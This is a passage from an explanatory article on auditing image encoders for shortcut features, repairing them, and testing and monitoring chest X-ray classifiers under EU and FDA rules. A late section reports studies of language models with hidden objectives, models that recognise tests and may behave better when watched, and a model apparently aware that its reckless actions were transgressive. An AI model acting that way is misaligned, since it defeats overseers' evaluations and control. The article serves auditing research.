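The July study argues that an encoder's internal layers need to change, even though switching scanners seems to shift all its vectors in roughly the same direction. After fine-tuning, H-optimus-0 could match tissue across scanners about eight layers earlier. This shows where the network changed, but the study did not test whether correcting the final vectors would also have worked. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also trained a small added component, using strongly distorted images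 instead of matched scans. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information but were more cautious about whether the features had become more robust.

### Whether one repair strengthens another shortcut

Removing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another, an effect that Li and colleagues named "Whac-a-Mole" in 2023. Suppose that in the training data a printed marker predicts the disease 95% of the time, a visible bed frame 90% and the actual sign of disease 80%. If developers erase the markers and retrain the model, the bed frame becomes the best available cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) links this effect to partial coverage, meaning that real data contain several shortcuts and any set of edited images addresses only some of them.

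The linear layer that Stojnić and colleagues trained only on JPEG settings also reduced traces of resizing and of the camera. They note that this contradicts the earlier finding, and suggest that encoders pick up a broad class of fine-grained traces instead of a separate cue for each setting. If so, a repair that suppresses fine-grained detail would weaken all of these traces at once. A printed marker and a bed frame have no such common basis, so erasing one leaves the other untouched.

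How the repair is trained may also matter. A classifier that is retrained after losing one shortcut lowers its error by finding another. The linear layer never receives the class labels, so finding another shortcut would not lower its loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because distorting images during ordinary training with labels also reduced several traces together. Testing both kinds of shortcut with the same repair would show how much depends on the shortcuts themselves, but nobody appears to have done this.

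In the meantime, an auditor can't assume that a repair had either effect. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that evaluations usually check only whether a model avoids the known shortcut, not whether it now uses meaningful features. After pruning CLIP's response to text, for example, an auditor should repeat the similarity explanations and check whether other features, such as faces, have become more prominent.

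### Repairing the encoder or each classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder, because otherwise every team that builds on it has to find and fix the same flaw. A flaw can also persist after it becomes known, since developers release new versions only occasionally and retraining is expensive. The fine-tuning results strengthen this argument, because a few hundred steps improved encoders that had taken far longer to train.

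Common methods for repairing a classifier give more weight to groups in which the shortcut fails, such as healthy patients whose scans carry the marker. These methods require group labels, which developers often lack. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that such groups are often very small, and that several shortcuts at once divide the data into even smaller ones. On the synthetic squares, where the shortcut failed in only 2% of the training examples, a widely used method of this kind had a gain of 20.8%, compared with 80.1% for training on DiDAE's edited images. Training on edited images needs no group labels, but it requires a suitable decoder and someone to judge the edits.

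Repairing an encoder for one task can remove information that another task needs. Camera and compression traces interfere with recognising the subject of a photograph, but they help to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with nearest-neighbour detectors. With an encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet, the detector was right 57.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and content did noticeably better. The researchers did not test whether their linear layer makes detection worse, but it removes the kind of information that appears to help. Similarly, lettering misleads a truck classifier but is essential for a system that reads documents.

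Some nuisance features are safer to remove from an encoder than others. It is hard to think of a diagnosis for which the make of the scanner is legitimate evidence, so scanner information is a good candidate for removal from a pathology encoder for all tasks, provided that tests on the intended tasks show no loss of biological information. A general image encoder should keep information about text, people and medical devices, because too many tasks use it as evidence. Classifiers that should ignore this information need their own repair, or a version of the encoder adapted to their field.

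The form of the repair also affects how easily users can reverse it. They can leave out a projection or an added linear layer when a task needs the information the repair removed. They can also undo fine-tuning if developers release the fine-tuned components separately and keep the original encoder available, but a system that switches between versions has to recompute its stored vectors and recheck its classifiers.

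## Where the audit fits before deployment

A hospital that needs an encoder for chest X-rays can do most of the audit before it trains a classifier. Suppose it wants to flag collapsed lungs, find small nodules and search its archive for similar cases. It has three candidate encoders and several thousand of its own X-rays. The table lists the audit steps in a sensible order, with what each one requires.

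| Step | Access to the encoder | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| List uses and nuisance variables | None | Staff who know the scanners and the diseases |
| Probe for both | Output vectors | Diagnoses, and records of scanner, ward and so on |
| Explain similarities | Weights and gradients, or output vectors for many masked images | Local films |
| Inspect dictionary features | Output vectors for a large collection | People to check the names |
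| Confirm by editing | Output vectors for altered films | Control edits |
| Repair or reject | Output vectors for a projection, weights for pruning or fine-tuning | A limit set in advance |
| Test the finished classifier | None beyond running it | Diagnosed films from other hospitals, with subgroup records |
| Monitor | Output vectors help but are not essential | Scanner and software records, and some later diagnoses |

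"Output vectors" here means that the hospital can run the encoder on any image, including an altered one. Stored vectors for old films are enough for probes and a dictionary, but not for tests that hide or edit parts of a film.

### Choosing the encoder

The staff first list everything about a film that should not affect each use, such as the make of scanner, the ward and any printed lettering. For collapsed lungs, the list should also include chest drains. The staff should also list what the encoder has to preserve, because an encoder can fail a task without relying on anything spurious.

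An audit before deployment can check whether a model's embeddings keep the fine detail needed to detect small nodules. A vision transformer divides a radiograph into patches and computes a vector for each, plus one summary vector for the whole image, and many users keep only the summary. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen encoders, including RAD-DINO, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. They blurred a square four or eight pixels wide in radiographs about 1,000 pixels wide, then trained linear probes to tell blurred images from untouched ones. Probes using the summary vector had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.503, which is chance level, while probes using the vectors of the affected patches were almost perfect.

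On real nodules, the loss was smaller. The AUROC ranged from 0.688 for BiomedCLIP to 0.836 for RAD-DINO with the summary vector, and from 0.899 to 0.964 with the patches that covered the nodule. The second range is an upper limit, because radiologists had already marked where the nodule was. "Discard" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for real nodules, but the summary vector clearly contains less information about them than the patches do. Muthyala and colleagues point out that tests on conditions visible across the whole film, such as an enlarged heart, do not reveal this loss. The hospital should therefore run a probe on the smallest finding it cares about, which takes an afternoon if the labelled films exist. A similarity explanation cannot replace the probe, because it can show only what the vector contains.

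Next, the staff train probes to predict the nuisance variables, keeping all of a patient's films on the same side of the train-test split, and count how many of each film's nearest neighbours share its ward or scanner. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) pairs accuracy with probes for the source of the data, but does not treat labels derived from metadata as true hospital labels. A hospital's own records need the same caution. For example, the direction of the X-ray beam partly indicates how ill the patient was, because staff usually X-ray bedridden patients from the front.

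Suppose the probes easily identify films from portable machines with all three encoders. This does not show what the encoders respond to, so the staff take pairs of portable films that an encoder rates as very similar and explain the similarities, using BiLRP if they have the weights or masking patches if they do not. The heart and lungs contribute most to the similarity for two encoders, but for the third it is the word "PORTABLE", which the machines print in a corner. A sparse autoencoder trained on the third encoder's vectors then reveals a feature for this word and another for a ward code that nobody had put on the list.

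Editing the films can test these leads. The staff paste the word onto 500 films from the fixed machines, and a scrambled patch of the same size and brightness onto unedited copies of those films. If the nearest neighbour becomes a portable film for 180 of the films with the word and 10 of those with the scrambled patch, the encoder responds to the word itself. These figures are invented, but any hospital that can run the encoder can make the comparison.

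The hospital should have decided beforehand how large an effect it will accept, because a team that already likes an encoder can find reasons to tolerate almost any result. It can reject the third encoder, or blank out the corner of every film before encoding and run the probes again. Blanking requires no access to the weights. Blanking would not help with the nodules, because information lost from the summary vector cannot be recovered from it. For that use, the hospital would need the patch vectors or a different encoder.

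### Testing the classifier at other hospitals

Adding a classifier for collapsed lungs to the chosen encoder introduces new ways to fail. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two complete networks on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on films from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks still ranked films well, but the thresholds above which they reported a disease, chosen on NIH films, worked badly elsewhere. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one case out of 121, although it ranked films for oedema with an AUROC above 0.82.

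Auditing the encoder could not have revealed this, because the threshold is not part of the encoder. It also cannot reveal some privacy risks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained 200 classifiers on frozen BiomedCLIP, DINOv2 and RAD-DINO vectors and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a patient had been in the training data. On RAD-DINO, the attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network trained for 30 passes over the data, although the two classifiers diagnosed about equally well. The strength of demographic encoding explained almost none of the differences in patients' exposure. Erasing the demographic information that a linear probe could read did not change the leak, but it narrowed the age-related gaps in missed diagnoses. If a probe can read age from the vectors, the hospital therefore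 has a reason to check fairness, but it has to test the classifier itself for leaks.

Tests of the finished classifier need enough films, and subgroups often have too few. The COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues built made ten errors on the 25 negative films from one collection, a rate of 40%. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ films, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

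With $p = 0.4$ and $n = 25$, this gives 40% plus or minus 19 percentage points, or about 21% to 59%. The slightly wider range given earlier comes from an exact method. A classifier that wrongly flags one healthy patient in five might still be useful as a first screen, but one that wrongly flags more than half would not be. The hospital cannot determine from 25 films which of these it has. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 370 negative films from the same kind of source.

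Rare diseases make the shortage worse. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained linear probes on a medical image-text encoder and compared results across two makes of scanner at a Spanish hospital. Of 21,770 test films, 82 showed a collapsed lung, and one make accounted for only four of those. Even a perfect score on those four would be weak evidence that a classifier works well on that make, because one that finds just 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in 20.

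### Monitoring after release

Once the classifier is in use, the hospital often learns the correct diagnosis late or never, so it needs warning signs that do not depend on knowing the diagnosis. Many suppliers show a heat map beside each prediction for this purpose. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether predictions tend to be correct when the heat map concentrates on the chest, and compared this signal with the classifier's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold.

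In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heat maps were most centred on the chest lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting findings by heat map was slightly worse than keeping them all. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011. For one network, it made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between maps and errors had reversed.

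The maps changed from one hospital to another, so a shift in their average could alert staff to a change in the films. But it would not show whether errors had become more common, because the direction of the shift varied with the disease and the network. A more useful routine would be to track the share of films the classifier flags on each scanner, have radiologists check a random sample every month, and repeat the probes and reset the threshold whenever the scanners or the image-processing software change.

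### The case for testing only the finished system

Someone could reasonably advise the hospital to skip every check before the classifier. Wrong diagnoses harm patients, whatever the vectors contain, and a classifier may not use a trace that a probe finds easily. A test on films from other hospitals, broken down by subgroup, measures the errors directly. It catches failures from every cause, including printed words, new resizing software and badly placed thresholds, and the supplier does not have to share any weights. Explanations can highlight a tag that a sound model doesn't use, or miss a blur that a flawed model does. Instead of spending weeks naming dictionary features, staff could collect a few hundred more films from a second hospital, and the interval above shows how much those films would help.

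This argument is strong, and the threshold failures at Stanford are good evidence for it. Its weakness is that testers can compare only the subgroups they have thought of and recorded. Kauffmann and colleagues could compare the COVID-19 classifier's accuracy across collections only because they knew each X-ray's source. The similarity explanations did not require that information.

Few testers would think to check some patient groups separately. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by how probable a disease was before the X-ray. For atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), the AUROC was 0.831 in the quarter of patients where the disease was least probable and 0.738 in the quarter where it was most probable. For oedema, it fell from 0.900 to 0.812. A single average hides that the classifiers are worst at distinguishing films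 with and without the disease among the patients most likely to have it.

Even when testers think to check a group, the labels that define it can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues relied partly on software to record which films showed a chest drain. When they looked at five films themselves, they found drains in three that the software had labelled as drain-free. Five films are too few to estimate an error rate, but these errors are reason enough to doubt a comparison between patients with and without drains.

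The amount of testing also grows quickly. Six yes-or-no variables, such as portable or fixed and drain or no drain, divide the patients into $2^6 = 64$ groups. Testing three classifiers on every group gives 192 results, many based on a handful of films, and the next classifier adds 64 more. The staff have to search the encoder only once for a response to lettering. They would still test each classifier afterwards, but they would know to collect portable films of healthy patients.

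There is some evidence that measuring representations reveals problems that accuracy does not. Gniewkowski's doctoral dissertation, *Rigorous Evaluation* (2025), proposes a repeated cycle of auditing a model with explanations, measuring the quality of its representations and making small targeted changes. In a case study on classifying web requests, tests of how the vectors clustered and how well they separated unfamiliar inputs revealed issues that the usual classification scores had not. However, one case study on web traffic is limited support for auditing X-ray encoders.

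A hospital that builds one classifier and can do only one kind of check should test the finished classifier. The case for auditing the encoder instead grows stronger as more systems share it.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can itself be a form of evaluation if its claims meet three scientific standards. Each claim must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong, and reproducible on other runs and other data. It must also be predictive, so that testers can use it to find failures before users do.

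"Pasting the word 'PORTABLE' onto a healthy outpatient's film will raise the classifier's score for a collapsed lung" is a much more useful finding than "The encoder attends to lettering" because it is specific enough for staff to check in an hour. They can also repeat the check with films from another year and use the finding to choose the next subgroup for testing. If the score does not change, they can drop the concern for that classifier.

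Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is about what interpretation could become. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention maps, which show where a transformer's attention layers assign weight, fail on all three.

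### What developers publish

Developers of pathology encoders have begun to publish one part of such an audit. According to BIFOLD, Aignostics released its encoder Atlas 2 in collaboration with the Mayo Clinic in January 2026, and used the PathoROB benchmark to support its claims that the encoder is robust to differences between hospitals. GenBio-PathFM, an encoder with downloadable weights, comes with both accuracy and PathoROB scores. The comparison site Histoboard also includes the benchmark.

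PathoROB scores let a buyer compare encoders before running anything. But Aignostics developed PathoROB with BIFOLD, so the company is reporting results on a test it helped design. A score also covers only the hospitals, tissues and nuisance variables in the benchmark. Once buyers look at the scores, developers have a reason to tune their encoders to them, as researchers did when they used the index to decide when to stop fine-tuning. A hospital should still run the neighbour counts on its own slides.

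Developers of language models are less concerned with vectors that other people will build on than with a model's internal activations while it writes or acts, which may reveal something that its output does not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective. They trained a language model to give its answers whatever qualities reward models (the systems that score answers during training) tend to overrate, then asked four teams who knew nothing of this to investigate the model. Wu and Che list the tools for this kind of work as behavioural probes, data analysis and sparse autoencoders. Their own reference atlases are meant to give such audits a shared list of features.

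Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. This gives some support to the case for deeper access, but only one team failed, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show how much the internal features contributed. An auditor of CLIP would have the weights but not the training data, which is more access than the fourth team had and less than the other three.

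The case for examining a model's representations has grown stronger since then, because language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model, reported that such comments were significantly more common than in earlier models. Judging by its internal representations, the model also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour were modest.

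Counting comments about tests probably understates the problem. Anthropic noted in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not always put its awareness of a test into words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, commented on tests much more often than its predecessor. Transformer reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within a week to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

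Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists large-scale monitoring of internal activations during training, and a study of the representations behind destructive actions, which Anthropic groups under "white-box analyses". An unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes sparse autoencoder features with names such as "security bypass" and "strategic manipulation". For Mythos 5, Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out, though someone who saw only the actions might have taken them for mistakes.

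Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the analysis of the models' internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The analysis serves as a check on the behavioural tests, which still make up most of the document. The card is the developer's account of its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of internals without the weights. As with image encoders, a feature's name is only a hypothesis to test by experiment.

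### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed when those duties apply. It dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists now apply from 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover apply from 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

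Medical devices belong to the second group. Machinery makers were relieved of some overlapping duties, but *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device industry's trade body MedTech Europe, confirms that medical devices were not exempted. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reaches the same conclusion. This could still change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify the device rules and alter the list of product laws that brings devices under these duties. Orrick also describes a new mechanism that lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own rules contain equivalent ones.

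The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include checks on training and test data, technical documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. None of these requires an audit of an encoder's representations, although a maker could use such an audit as evidence of robustness. The 2026 changes widen the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict safeguards. This makes probes that use such data easier to run lawfully, but Orrick notes that the changes create no duty to look for bias.

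The supplier of the encoder has lighter obligations than the maker of the diagnostic system. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs, but it exempts suppliers who release a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Duties on general-purpose models already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not defer them. An encoder that only turns X-rays into vectors would probably fall outside that category, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate text, images or video as a criterion.

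In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-based devices before sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks makers to describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant subgroups and plan for monitoring. It does not ask them to audit representations, and such guidance is not binding. Under separate FDA guidance, a maker can obtain approval in advance for specified future changes. Without that approval, repairing an approved device by replacing or fine-tuning its encoder could require a new review.

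Both systems therefore focus on the finished product. A hospital needs the encoder's weights if it wants to use gradients to explain similarities, or to fine-tune the encoder to remove its response to the hospital's own scanners. It must either obtain the weights through its contract with the supplier or choose an encoder that anyone can download.
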